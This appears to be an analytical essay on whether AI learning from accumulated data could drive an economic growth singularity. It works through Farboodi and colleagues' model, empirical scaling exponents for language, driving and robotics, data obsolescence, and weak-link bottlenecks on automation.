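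The theorem assumes that all tasks are alike, that data from one task is useless for others, and that the number of workers is fixed. Farboodi and colleagues call this the "most pessimistic" case "in some sense", and they expect growth to be at least as fast if data from one task helps with others or if tasks substitute more easily for each other. They regard the assumption of identical tasks as largely cosmetic, except in its effect on the share of tasks that machines do, because automation can stall when tasks differ and σ is above 1/η.

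"Pessimistic" seems too strong a word for that assumption when tasks are complements. If an economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions and its machines are four times as productive in half of the tasks as in the other half, it has to put most of its machines into the less productive half. Its output is then 36% lower than if machines were equally productive in every task, with the same average. The lower output would delay the singularity but not prevent it, because the exponents that determine whether growth explodes stay the same.

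### A model with two stocks

A reduced version of the model, which comes from none of the works cited, shows where the singularity comes from. It leaves out workers and depreciation, and the economy invests a fixed share s of its output:

Y = f × D^η × K

dD/dt = Y

dK/dt = sY

In the first equation, output is the number of machines times the productivity of each. In the other two, each unit of output adds one unit to the data stock and s units to the capital stock.

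Suppose first that capital is fixed. The amount of data added each year is then proportional to D^η, and since η is below one, growth slows as in the previous section. With η = 0.2 and data initially growing at 3% a year, after a century data growth falls to 0.9% and output growth falls from 0.6% to 0.2%.

If capital grows but data stays fixed, as if firms threw away all new records, each machine has a constant productivity A. Capital then grows exponentially at the rate sA, where s is the share of output invested. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that a machine can build per year. If a machine can build 0.3 machines a year and the economy invests a tenth of its output, capital grows at 3% a year forever. Growth in this model can't be faster than exponential unless machines improve.

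When both stocks grow, capital gains s units for every unit of new data. The amounts that the economy started with matter less and less, and K settles down to s times D. If it starts at that ratio, it stays there, and substituting K = sD into the equation for data gives

dD/dt = s × f × D^(1+η)

The exponent is above one, so there is a singularity. Capital contributes exactly one to the exponent because machines can build machines without diminishing returns, and data contributes η. The excess exponent is therefore η itself, and the date is

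T = 1/(η × g0)

where g0 is the initial growth rate of the two stocks. Solow's formula gives the same date if η takes the place of his h. For example, a capital stock worth three years of output, a saving rate of 9% and η = 0.2 give 3/(0.09 × 0.2), or about 167 years.

Any η above zero is enough for a singularity, whereas Arrow's model with a fixed labour force needs a learning exponent above one. Groth (2016), in *Learning by investing*, excludes exponents above one because they would produce infinite output in finite time, which he considers implausible. The same rule would exclude every positive η here, including values far too small to notice in a factory. So anyone who thinks a singularity is implausible has to reject some other part of the model, such as the assumption that more data always makes machines better or that capital can do everything.

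### The link between productivity and output

Farboodi and colleagues explain their result with a slightly different calculation. They write output as Y = AK and look only at the growth that comes from new machines, ignoring the direct gain from better ones. With capital depreciating at rate δ, this gives

dY/dt ≥ A × dK/dt = (s − δ/A) × A × Y

If A were constant, growth would be exponential at best. Suppose instead that 1% more output always comes with ω% more productivity, so that A = Y^ω. The right-hand side then contains Y^(1+ω), and output becomes infinite in finite time for any positive ω.

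In the reduced model, this constant elasticity arises because productivity is proportional to D^η, while output is proportional to D^(1+η), since capital grows in step with data. Productivity is therefore proportional to output raised to the power η/(1+η). When η is 0.2, this exponent is one sixth, so a doubling of output comes with machines that are 12% more productive.

The shortcut shows that a singularity occurs but puts it somewhat too late, because it leaves out part of the growth. With η = 0.2, no depreciation and stocks that initially grow at 3% a year, it gives 200 years instead of 167.

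### How many years it takes

The table applies T = 1/(η × g0) to several growth rates. (These figures, and the others in the rest of this section that are not attributed to anyone, are illustrations and come from none of the works cited.)

| Returns to data (η) | Stocks initially grow at 3% | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 333 years | 100 years | 33 years |
| 0.2 | 167 years | 50 years | 17 years |
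| 0.5 | 67 years | 20 years | 7 years |

The growth rates here are those of the stocks. Output grows 1 + η times as fast, because machines get both more numerous and better. With η = 0.2, if output grows at 3%, the stocks grow at only 2.5%, and the singularity is 200 years away instead of 167. These times are counted from when machines do nearly all the work. Today's growth depends heavily on workers and on inventions that people make, so one can't put a current growth rate into the formula and count from today.

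The next table follows the 3% case with η = 0.2.

| Years elapsed | Growth rate of the stocks | Productivity of a machine | Data and capital | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 83 | 6% | 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 125 | 12% | 4 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 150 | 30% | 10 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 158 | 60% | 20 | 3.2 million | 64 million |

Capital's growth rate equals the saving rate times the productivity of a machine, so it can increase tenfold only if machines become ten times as productive. At η = 0.2, this requires 100,000 times as much data. By then, capital has also grown by a factor of 100,000 and output by a factor of a million.

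With weak returns to data, an economy could run into physical limits long before its growth looked anything like a singularity. If a limit stops the process once output has risen a thousandfold, that happens after 114 years, when the stocks are growing at 9.5% a year. The economy would be far richer than under constant growth, which would have multiplied output by about 60, but its growth rate would have only roughly tripled. At η = 0.5, the same rise in output makes growth ten times as fast.

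### When the stocks start out of step

The formula assumes that data and capital initially grow at the same rate. If they don't, the growth of capital matters much more. With η = 0.2, the singularity arrives after about 110 years if data initially grows at 30% a year and capital at 3%, but after about 24 years if capital grows at 30% and data at 3%.

A boom in data alone does little to speed up the growth of capital. A tenfold increase in data makes machines only 58% more productive, which raises capital growth from 3% to 4.8%. But a boom in capital quickly increases the flow of data, because ten times as many machines produce at least ten times as many records per year. Within about a decade, data is growing nearly as fast as capital.

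In this model, a construction boom in robots and data centres would therefore bring the singularity closer than an equally fast boom in data collection would. This is true only if the machines can do all the work, including building more machines. A boom in one sector of an economy that still needs workers elsewhere would not have the same effect.

### The end of the long tail

Investment also shortens the long period in which people still do a small share of the tasks. In the symmetric economy, labour's share of tasks is L/Y, so it halves whenever output doubles. With fixed capital and η = 0.2, an economy in which people do 2% of the tasks after 100 years takes another 1,500 years to reach 1%. Its data is growing by 1.25% a year at year 100. If its capital started growing at that rate then, reaching 1% would take only about 44 years.

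People still do some tasks at every date before T, though their share of tasks becomes tiny. Farboodi and colleagues confirm that wages still stagnate when capital accumulates, even though total output goes to infinity.

### How the proof deals with workers and depreciation

The reduced model leaves out workers and wear, and most of the proof consists of showing that neither can prevent the singularity. The proof first assumes that the saving rate never falls below some positive floor s. The complete symmetric economy follows

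dD/dt = L + K × D^η

dK/dt = s(L + K × D^η) − δK

At first, machines may be so unproductive that they wear out faster than their own output could replace them, so an economy of machines alone would keep shrinking. But workers produce at least L units every period, and each unit adds to the data stock. Data therefore grows without limit even if there are hardly any machines, and so does the productivity of each machine. Eventually, the invested part of machine output exceeds depreciation. Since data never shrinks in this model, capital grows from then on.

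Farboodi and colleagues next compare the economy with an imaginary one that starts with the same stocks of data and capital but has no labour and always saves at the floor rate. More data makes capital grow faster and more capital makes data grow faster, so an economy that is ahead in both stocks can never fall behind. Proving that the imaginary economy has a singularity is therefore enough to prove that the original economy has one too.

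In the imaginary economy, machine productivity rises without limit while the rate of depreciation stays the same, so depreciation eventually uses up only a tiny part of investment. Capital then gains nearly s units for every unit of new data, just as in the reduced model, and after a while the capital stock is always at least some fixed fraction of the data stock. If b is that fraction,

dD/dt ≥ b × D^(1+η)

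This is the familiar law with an exponent above one. If D has the value D2 at the time t2 from which the inequality holds, data and output become infinite no later than

t2 + 1/(η × b × D2^η)

The second term is again T = 1/(η × g0), since b × D2^η is the growth rate that the inequality guarantees at t2.

This bound is the closest the paper comes to a date, but it can't be converted into a year because the proof requires only that t2 be "large enough" and the model's periods have no fixed length in calendar time. The appendix contains simulations with a saving rate of 2% and depreciation of 1% per period, but their starting values are round numbers, such as one unit of capital and one unit of data per task, rather than measurements of a real economy.

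The printed proof contains a small error. To guarantee that capital grows, it requires machine output to exceed depreciation, when the saved part of that output must exceed depreciation. The theorem still holds, because data grows without limit and so this stricter condition is eventually met. But the error shows how little the proof establishes about timing. With a saving rate of 20%, machines have to be five times as productive to meet the stricter condition, which takes 3,125 times as much data at η = 0.2.

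### Why the household keeps saving

The argument so far requires the saving rate to stay above some floor. A household that expects infinite riches might prefer to stop saving and consume its income instead, and if saving fell to zero quickly enough, the loop would stop. The last part of the proof shows that an optimal path exists on which this doesn't happen.

As machines become more productive, the return on saving rises. Suppose that it reaches 50% a year after depreciation, with ρ at 2% and θ at 2. The household then wants its consumption to grow at 24% a year. It can't keep that up while consuming nearly everything the economy makes, because output would soon fall behind. The desired growth of consumption therefore forces it to keep investing. On the path that Farboodi and colleagues construct, the saving rate approaches

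s = 1/((1+η) × θ)

With η = 0.2, this is 42% when θ is 2 and 21% when θ is 4. When θ is below 0.83, the formula gives an impossible value above 100%, so the theorem has to rely on the definition of optimality that involves infinite utility.

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion for a simpler economy, in which machines are perfect substitutes for workers and improve at a constant rate. Consumption then grows double-exponentially. They find that a fall in saving could prevent this acceleration only if θ rose without limit, and fast enough, as people got richer. They add that saving might well rise, because automation moves income from wages to capital, and people who live off capital currently save a larger share of their income than people who live off wages. In some models, saving falls instead because most capital belongs to retirees who care little about the distant future.

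Solow saw "no redeeming social value" in using a single household that plans over an infinite future to describe a real capitalist economy. The singularity doesn't depend on that household, since any fixed saving rate above zero produces it. Including the household only shows that a saving rate above zero is compatible with rational behaviour.

### What depreciation does to the date

Depreciation can't prevent the singularity in this model, but it can delay it by decades or centuries. In an economy of machines alone, with η = 0.2, investment adds 8% a year to the capital stock, wear removes 5%, and data grows at 3%. The singularity then arrives after about 108 years, compared with 73 if the machines never wore out.

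Among economies whose capital has the same net growth rate, those with depreciation reach the singularity sooner. If nothing wears out and both stocks grow at 3%, the singularity takes 167 years, 59 years longer than in the example with wear. Higher productivity increases the 8% that investment adds but not the 5% that wear removes. Doubling productivity therefore raises net growth from 3% to 11% with wear, but only from 3% to 6% without it. Someone who observed only the net growth of capital and ignored depreciation would expect the singularity too late.

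The delay is much longer if machines can't yet replace themselves. To replace itself, a machine must produce at least δ/s of its own cost each year, where δ is the depreciation rate and s is the saving rate. With depreciation of 5% and a saving rate of 20%, that is a quarter of its cost. Below that level, the economy needs workers' output to help replace the machines that wear out. If the amount of data stayed fixed, capital would settle at the level where investment from total output, including what workers make, just covered this replacement. Labour's share of tasks would then equal the proportional shortfall in machine productivity. For example, if machines had 80% of the productivity they need to replace themselves, people would do 20% of the tasks.

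An economy that starts at this 80% mark, with inherited data equal to 20 years of its production and η = 0.2, has to triple its data before machines can replace themselves, which takes about 35 years. Its output grows by less than 1% a year in the first decade, by about 2% a year after a century and by about 3% after 150 years. It reaches the singularity after roughly 270 years, and for most of that time its growth would look slow by today's standards.

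If machines have half the required productivity, people do half the tasks, and data has to increase 32-fold before machines can sustain themselves. With the same saving, depreciation and inherited data, this phase alone takes at least 190 years. Deliberate research, which the model leaves out, could shorten it by raising f, the efficiency with which machines use data.

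## Whether productivity keeps rising as data accumulates

The singularity theorem requires machines' productivity to rise without limit as data accumulates. If productivity has a ceiling, however high, growth speeds up for a while and then settles at a constant exponential rate. Most formulas that researchers fit to AI performance include such a ceiling, although finite experiments can't prove that it exists. Measured returns to data are positive but differ between tasks by a factor of ten or more, and in some cases shrink quickly as data accumulates.

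The theorem also assumes that data never goes out of date and that everyone can use it for free. If data does go out of date, the economy has to pass a threshold before its growth can explode. If companies keep their data to themselves, the singularity comes later but still comes. (Calculations in this section that carry no attribution are illustrations and come from none of the works cited.)

### From error to productivity

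AI researchers measure a model's errors with a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is its average surprise at the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the losses of several hundred language models with the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. A bigger model shrinks the second term and more data shrinks the third, but nothing shrinks E.

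Farboodi and colleagues leave E out. They argue that computing power is growing so much faster than data that the term with N will hardly matter, which makes the loss roughly 1/D^β. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% each year while the compute used to train language models quadruples. If productivity is the inverse of the loss, raised to some power k, the returns to data η equal k times β. Scaling experiments measure β but not k, which relates statistical error to economic output.

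### What a floor does to the singularity

Putting E back limits how high productivity can rise. With k equal to one and a very large model, productivity is 1/(E + B/D^β), which cannot exceed 1/E. The growth rate of capital therefore has a ceiling too.

The table shows what happens to the example in which η is 0.2, data and capital both start out growing at 3%, and the singularity comes after 167 years. The other two columns assume that a tenth or a half of the initial error is irreducible and that the rest shrinks as D^(−0.2).

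| Years elapsed | Growth of the stocks, no floor | A tenth of the error irreducible | Half of the error irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 83 | 6% | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| 125 | 12% | 8.1% | 4.3% |
| 150 | 30% | 11% | 4.5% |
| 167 | Infinite | 14% | 4.7% |
| 250 | – | 29% | 5.4% |
| Limit | – | 30% | 6% |

A tenfold rise in productivity would still transform the economy, and for most of a century its path would be hard to distinguish from one leading to a singularity. A doubling would leave growth within the range some countries have already experienced.

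The theorem's singularity would still occur if productivity rose much more slowly with data than a power law, but not if productivity had a ceiling. Even productivity that rises forever may not rise fast enough. If it rises in proportion to the logarithm of data, data grows like A in Ord's example, dA/dt = A log A. The growth rate then keeps increasing, but output stays finite at every date. If productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm raised to any power above one, there is a singularity.

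Farboodi and colleagues defend unlimited productivity by arguing that automation depends on the cost of doing a task with capital, and that this cost would fall to zero even if productivity stayed fixed, provided capital accumulated. This is a reasonable defence of their result on automation. As long as machines can at least replace themselves, a growing capital stock pushes labour's share of tasks towards zero even after each machine has stopped improving. But the argument doesn't support a singularity, because capital with constant productivity grows only exponentially. They also describe their assumption as an extreme version of the idea that AI systems saturate more slowly than people do, but in this model saturating slowly is very different from never saturating.

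Strong returns to data aren't sufficient for a singularity either. *Total Output of the Future* (Kurniady, 2025), a theoretical paper by an independent researcher, multiplies the stock of self-learning AI by the stock of data and raises the product to a power. That power increases with the logarithm of the product, so returns eventually become stronger than in any ordinary power law. Kurniady still proves that output stays finite at every date, assuming that the growth rates of AI and data never exceed a fixed bound. Under that assumption, the logarithm of the AI term can rise no faster than the square of time.

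That assumption determines the answer. In Farboodi and colleagues' economy, output is the flow of new data, so the growth rate of data rises without limit as machines improve. Kurniady's economy would also have a singularity if it generated data this way. The two models differ on whether more output produces more data, and Farboodi and colleagues' assumption that it does seems more natural, at least for tasks that leave usable records.

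### Whether the floor is real

Many sentences can continue in more than one way, so in theory even the best possible predictor of text is sometimes wrong. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies the floor, E, with this predictor's loss and splits it into two parts. Extra context, such as the details of a client's case, removes one part. The other is subjective and remains whatever the context. Better access to information could therefore lower the floor, but not to zero.

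Estimating its height is much harder. Kim and colleagues trained language models on between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They limited the data and treated compute as unlimited, which is close to the case Farboodi and colleagues have in mind. For each of three training methods, they fitted a curve to the losses at four amounts of data and got loss floors between 1.89 and 1.96. Their best method has an estimated loss of 3.17 at 200 million tokens. If productivity were the inverse of the loss, going from 200 million tokens to infinite data would raise it by less than 70%.

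Other fits also show why such numbers support only weak conclusions. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which studies models of text and images, imposes a common floor on its curves and describes it as an assumption that observations at finite scale can't confirm. Assuming a lower floor makes every fitted exponent smaller. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a floor so close to zero that the data don't resolve it, although in theory it must be positive. Without far more data, a curve with a steep exponent and a high floor can look almost the same as one with a shallow exponent and no floor.

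The choice of productivity measure may matter more than the height of the floor. If one extrapolates Kim and colleagues' curve to ten trillion tokens, the loss comes within about 5% of its minimum. If productivity is measured as the inverse of the loss, AI systems trained on that much text would have almost nothing left to gain from more of it. This is hard to believe, since small differences in loss can go with large differences in what a model can do. One could instead use the inverse of the *excess* loss, the part above the floor, in which case productivity would follow an exact power law and rise forever as data accumulates.

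But a language model with no excess loss would only be a perfect imitator of the people who wrote its training text. Using the excess loss keeps the mathematics working, but it implies that such a model would be infinitely productive. That is a strange claim about economics, because the model might be far cheaper and faster than those people, yet its productivity would still be finite.

The inverse of the error rate makes more sense for failures. A machine that makes a mistake in one step out of 100 can complete 100 steps on average before its first mistake, and halving its error rate doubles that number. This could be worth a lot in long jobs that any mistake would ruin. But even a robot that never fails can assemble only a limited number of parts per hour. Once failures are rare, further gains in output have to come from faster or cheaper machines, and a power law for errors does not predict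 either.

### Measured returns in language and driving

A floor on the loss also means that the fitted exponent β overstates the returns to data. Adding 1% more data raises the inverse of the loss by only β% times the share of the loss above the floor. In Kim and colleagues' fit, β is between 0.23 and 0.24, but only about 40% of the loss at 200 million tokens is above the floor. The implied η is 0.09, and it falls as data accumulates.

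Their experiments also show that better methods can substitute for data. Stronger regularisation, which keeps a model from memorising its training text, and averaging many separately trained models gave the same loss as the standard method with 5.17 times as much data. The three methods have nearly the same exponent, so this advantage should stay about the same at larger scales. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, it would raise f, the efficiency with which machines use data, but leave η unchanged. At η = 0.2, 5.17 times as much data makes machines 39% more productive.

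Driving is closer to the model, because cars produce data while they do their job. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a system to turn camera images into a planned path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They measured the distance between the end of the planned path and the human driver's position three seconds later. This error falls towards a floor with an exponent of about 0.4. Because the floor is more than half of the error even at 16 hours, their fitted curve implies an η of 0.18 at that point and only 0.03 at 8,192 hours. They estimate that cutting the remaining error by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data, and cutting it by 5% would take 273,000.

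Part of this floor comes from the model rather than the task. A larger network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. In simulated highway driving, however, the distance between failures levelled off at about a kilometre after 256 hours of training data, and larger networks didn't help. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to imitation, because a car that drifts out of its lane gets into situations that are missing from the human driving data it learned from.

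Two other driving studies found no such plateau. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by the robotaxi company Waymo. The loss fell as a power of training compute, and performance in simulated traffic also improved. Model size and data grew together, so the results don't isolate the effect of data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied the number of training scenes and, in most situations, found a power law for collisions and for reaching the destination. The plateau may therefore come from Naumann and colleagues' simple system or from their two test scenarios.

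Baniodeh and colleagues trained only on trips with a human safety driver at the wheel, excluding all autonomous miles to maintain data quality. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, however, a machine's output adds as much to the data stock as a worker's does, and near the singularity machines produce almost all new data. A system that only imitates would learn little from recordings of itself. The loop therefore requires machines that learn from the results of their actions, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success.

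### Measured returns in robotics and factories

Robots need much more data to improve at tasks that demand more precision. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated robot arm three tasks from demonstrations, such as inserting a peg into a hole. The failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations. With a clearance of 10 millimetres, the exponent was 0.72, so halving the failure rate takes 2.6 times as many demonstrations. With 4 millimetres, the exponent was 0.19, so halving it takes 38 times as many. When the arm had to stack narrow blocks, the exponent was as low as 0.06, so halving the failure rate would take about 100,000 times as many.

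Xu and colleagues also fitted a minimum error that more demonstrations alone cannot reduce, about 2.4 millimetres for the peg. This minimum depended on the robot's cameras and the quality of the demonstrations, so better information lowers it, as it does for language.

*EgoScale* (2026) comes closest to using data that is a by-product of work. It trained robot hands on first-person video of people using their own hands, and the recordings were noisy and didn't match the robots' tasks. As the data grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, average task completion rose from 30% to 71%. Treating completion as productivity implies an η of 0.29, and the inverse of the failure rate happens to give the same figure. The two measures must soon diverge, because completion can't exceed 100% and, at the same pace per tenfold increase in data, would reach that limit at around 170,000 hours.

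In *EgoScale*, prediction error falls linearly with the logarithm of hours of data, and *Motus2* (2026) found nearly the same pattern between 2,000 and 20,000 hours. Error cannot be negative, so the line must bend somewhere, but a twentyfold range of data is too narrow to show where.

Factories offer a different kind of evidence in Wright's law, which holds that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production is almost exactly what Farboodi and colleagues call data, and cost is an economic measure, so there is no need to guess k. The airframe and Liberty ship figures from Arrow's time correspond to exponents η between 0.17 and 0.35. With initial growth of 3%, these values would put the singularity 95 to 196 years away.

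But those figures describe workers, managers and engineers getting better together, not machines learning from records. New tools and larger batches also lowered costs. And when production grows steadily, cumulative production and time rise together, so it is hard to separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway. Wright's law makes an η of 0.2 or 0.3 plausible for a while, but it is no reason to expect the same η after 17 doublings, the number needed for a tenfold gain at η = 0.2.

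| Evidence | Source | Fitted exponent | Implied η if productivity is the inverse of error or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Kim and colleagues | 0.23–0.24 | 0.09 at 200 million tokens, then falling |
| Planned driving path | Naumann and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.18 at 16 hours, 0.03 at 8,192 hours |
| Simulated robot arm | Xu and colleagues | 0.06–0.72 | 0.06–0.72, lower for more exact work |
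| Robot hands | *EgoScale* | – | 0.29 between 1,000 and 20,000 hours |
| Airframes and ships | Wright, and wartime shipyard records | 0.17–0.35 | 0.17–0.35 |

Farboodi and colleagues use a value of 0.2 in their simulations, which is within this range, but other values in the range would make the time to the singularity several times shorter or longer. If an economy needs all its tasks done, the ones with low returns, such as precise manual work, will probably matter most.

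### When data goes out of date

Farboodi and colleagues argue that data doesn't depreciate, because a task stays the same, so a system that has learned to do it can always do it. The equation for data in their simulation appendix does contain a depreciation term, but the theorem has none. Real tasks, however, change as products, laws and software change, and a machine learns very little from a recording of someone using a discontinued program.

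Suppose that a fraction μ of the data stock becomes useless every year and, to keep the algebra short, that machines wear out at the same rate. In an economy without workers, both stocks then grow at

g = s × f × D^η − μ

where s is the saving rate. If new production adds less than μ to the stocks, they shrink, machines get worse, and the stocks shrink faster. If it adds more, growth accelerates and becomes infinite after

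T = ln(1 + μ/g0)/(η × μ)

years. Take η = 0.2 and μ = 5%. If production adds 8% a year to the stocks, the singularity is 98 years away. If it adds 5.5%, the wait is 240 years, and if it adds 4.9% the singularity never comes.

Workers make the threshold easier to pass, because their output keeps adding data and capital even while machines are unproductive, but they can't guarantee that the economy passes it. To sustain both stocks without workers' help, a machine must produce μ/s of its own cost each year. At η = 0.2, if machines with only the data that human work alone would maintain reach at least 58% of this required productivity, the economy passes the threshold by itself. If they reach only 50%, an economy that starts with little data settles into a state where people do about 40% of the tasks forever. To escape, it would need a boom that raised its data and capital more than tenfold.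 When data lasts forever, by contrast, its stock grows without limit and every economy eventually passes the threshold.

Rapid progress could make data obsolete. Tom Davidson gives the example of AI research in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. Today's systems understand current techniques because people have written millions of posts and programs about them, but no such body of text will exist for new techniques that AI systems invent. Davidson argues that this slows progress without stopping its acceleration, because each new generation of techniques faces roughly the same shortage of data.

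The equations support this reasoning if each 1% rise in output makes a fixed percentage of data useless. The economy then ends up with less data per machine, but the exponent stays the same and the singularity still occurs. The threshold comes from data that goes out of date even when output isn't growing.

### Who pays for data and who gets to use it

Free data helps machines but distorts incentives, because firms ignore what their records are worth to others. In Proposition 6, Farboodi and colleagues analyze this problem in an economy with a fixed amount of capital, no workers and two groups of tasks, one of which starts with more data. A machine's contribution to the future is the number of records it produces times the value of each record. Machines produce more records in the data-rich group, but when σ is below 1/η, each record is worth so much more in the data-poor group that the market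 puts too little capital there. When σ is above 1/η, the market puts too little capital into the data-rich group. It divides capital correctly only when σ equals 1/η.

The proposition concerns the mix of data, not the total. The same reasoning suggests that an economy that can build machines will build too few of them, because their owners earn nothing when others use the data the machines produce. A market economy would then reach the singularity later than it could.

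Real companies can often keep their data to themselves. According to Forethought's essay, companies today refuse by default to let AI systems train on their data, because their records may be their main advantage and a system trained on them could serve their competitors. Firms that sell AI to businesses therefore promise never to train on their customers' data.

If firms hoard their data, the singularity comes later but still happens, because the exponent doesn't change. Suppose 100 equal firms do the same tasks and each trains only on its own records, so each has 1% of the data. At η = 0.2, machines are then 60% less productive than they would be with shared data, and the wait for the singularity grows from 167 years to about 420. If data also goes out of date, though, that loss of productivity could keep an economy below the threshold permanently.

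Davidson expects companies to release their data eventually. An AI company could earn so much from using the data across the whole economy that it could pay the owner more than the owner's expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's shares. Alternatively, the two could agree that the AI system trained on the owner's data would work only for the owner. He admits that managers might hold out for more money, distrust the AI company or want to keep running their business, and that employees might resist. But he thinks firms in competitive industries could not refuse for long once a rival had accepted.

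The argument for exclusive deals is more convincing, but such deals leave data in separate pools, as in the example of the 100 firms. High prices for data would bring it together, but those prices depend on how valuable AI has already become. Davidson describes a world in which AI systems have already improved themselves far beyond today's level, and he attributes the lack of such sales today to the much smaller gains on offer. An economy that has to learn from ordinary production would start with those smaller gains, so prices would do least to release data in the early decades, when the loop is slowest.

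## Whether capital can replace every scarce input

Better machines lead to a singularity only if the economy can also make more of everything else that production needs. No factory makes people or land. If some essential work stays human forever and tasks are complements, output has a ceiling, however much data accumulates. Land, energy and minerals matter in a different way: the returns to data have to exceed the share of output that depends on them. Physical limits could also stop a loop that starts slowly before its growth rate has risen even fourfold. (Calculations below without a named source are illustrations.)

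### Work that only people can do

Suppose that people keep a fixed share h of the tasks because machines can't do them at any price, while machines become infinitely productive at the rest. In the task economy of Farboodi and colleagues, all L workers then crowd into the human tasks. If σ is below one, output can't exceed

L × (1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of what the same workers would produce without machines.

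| Share of tasks that stays human | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 10% | 27 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 72 | 400 | 3.2 million |
| 1% | 720 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

Part of this rise has already happened. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If all tasks were alike, an 81% share would mean that output is already 5.3 times what the workers could make alone. If σ is 0.3 and 5% of tasks are reserved for people, output could then rise only about fourteenfold more.

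Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same formula in a review of the arguments for and against growth of 30% a year or more. They stress how high the ceiling on output can be. If people keep a tenth of the tasks and σ is 0.5, output can rise a hundredfold, which would mean explosive growth unless the rise took many decades. If people keep a quarter and σ is one third, output can rise only eightfold, which they accept could well rule out explosive growth.

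Jones and Tonetti get much smaller numbers from similar mathematics. They suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, and find that GDP rises by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3. Their calculation holds everything else constant, so the people who did this work produce nothing elsewhere. If those people moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, GDP would rise by about 48%. Accountants can't quickly become nurses, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to the first few years.

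### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits what the whole economy can produce. Their model resembles the data model, except that machines improve through research instead of data, and the economy funds that research out of its output.

They set σ at 0.3. They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. These should overstate σ, because firms can also respond to prices by switching a task from people to machines. They add that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. This is what one would expect if computers and other inputs are complements.

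Jones and Tonetti's growth accounting suggests that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at given tasks since 1950. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks. If firms had used machines only for the tasks they already did in 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then. The weak point is the data on automation, which come from OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool they asked to judge when machines took over each task. If automation went half as fast as the tool estimated, the minimum gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

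In the simulations, long-run growth depends on how good machines can get at the last remaining tasks. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. If machines have at least some ability at every task, they take over all work at a finite date and growth explodes. In the middle case, the share of work done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth may or may not explode.

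Jones and Tonetti run the model with two rates of machine improvement. If machines improve as fast as they have in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% above its old trend. At this rate, all three cases look the same for 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

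The faster version takes about 40 years to reach infinity. A data loop that starts with the same output growth of 4.2% takes 143 years at η = 0.2, even if machines already do nearly all the work. Weak returns to data can therefore slow an explosion more than weak links do.

The slower version comes surprisingly close to exploding as well. In the middle case, growth explodes if a measure of feedback, Φ, is above one. Roughly,

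Φ = (p + x/(1−σ))/g

where p is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is output growth. For private business, p is 0.5%, x is 1.7% and g is 3%, which puts Φ just below one. (The full model gives 0.95, and growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year.) With x above about 1.75%, the formula would predict an explosion instead. No one can measure automation that precisely, least of all with a chatbot, so the model says much more about the next few decades than about whether a singularity eventually happens.

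Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. In a blog post about this work, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of the reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, and mainly for that reason predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

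### What moves the automation boundary

As long as people do some tasks, output has a finite ceiling, which rises as their share of tasks falls. If machines take on 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year and σ is 0.3, the ceiling rises by about 2.4% a year. Automation can therefore continue forever without speeding up growth. A singularity requires the human share to reach zero by a finite date.

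An earlier model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones has this feature. As Jones and Tonetti describe it, machines in that model never get better at a task, and the modeller sets the pace of automation. Bottlenecks can keep growth modest even when automation is nearly complete, but growth can explode if AI does all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also take the pace of automation as given. They rank tasks by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a complexity limit that rises over time. Machines eventually do everything if human tasks have a maximum complexity, but people always have work if some tasks are always more complex than the limit.

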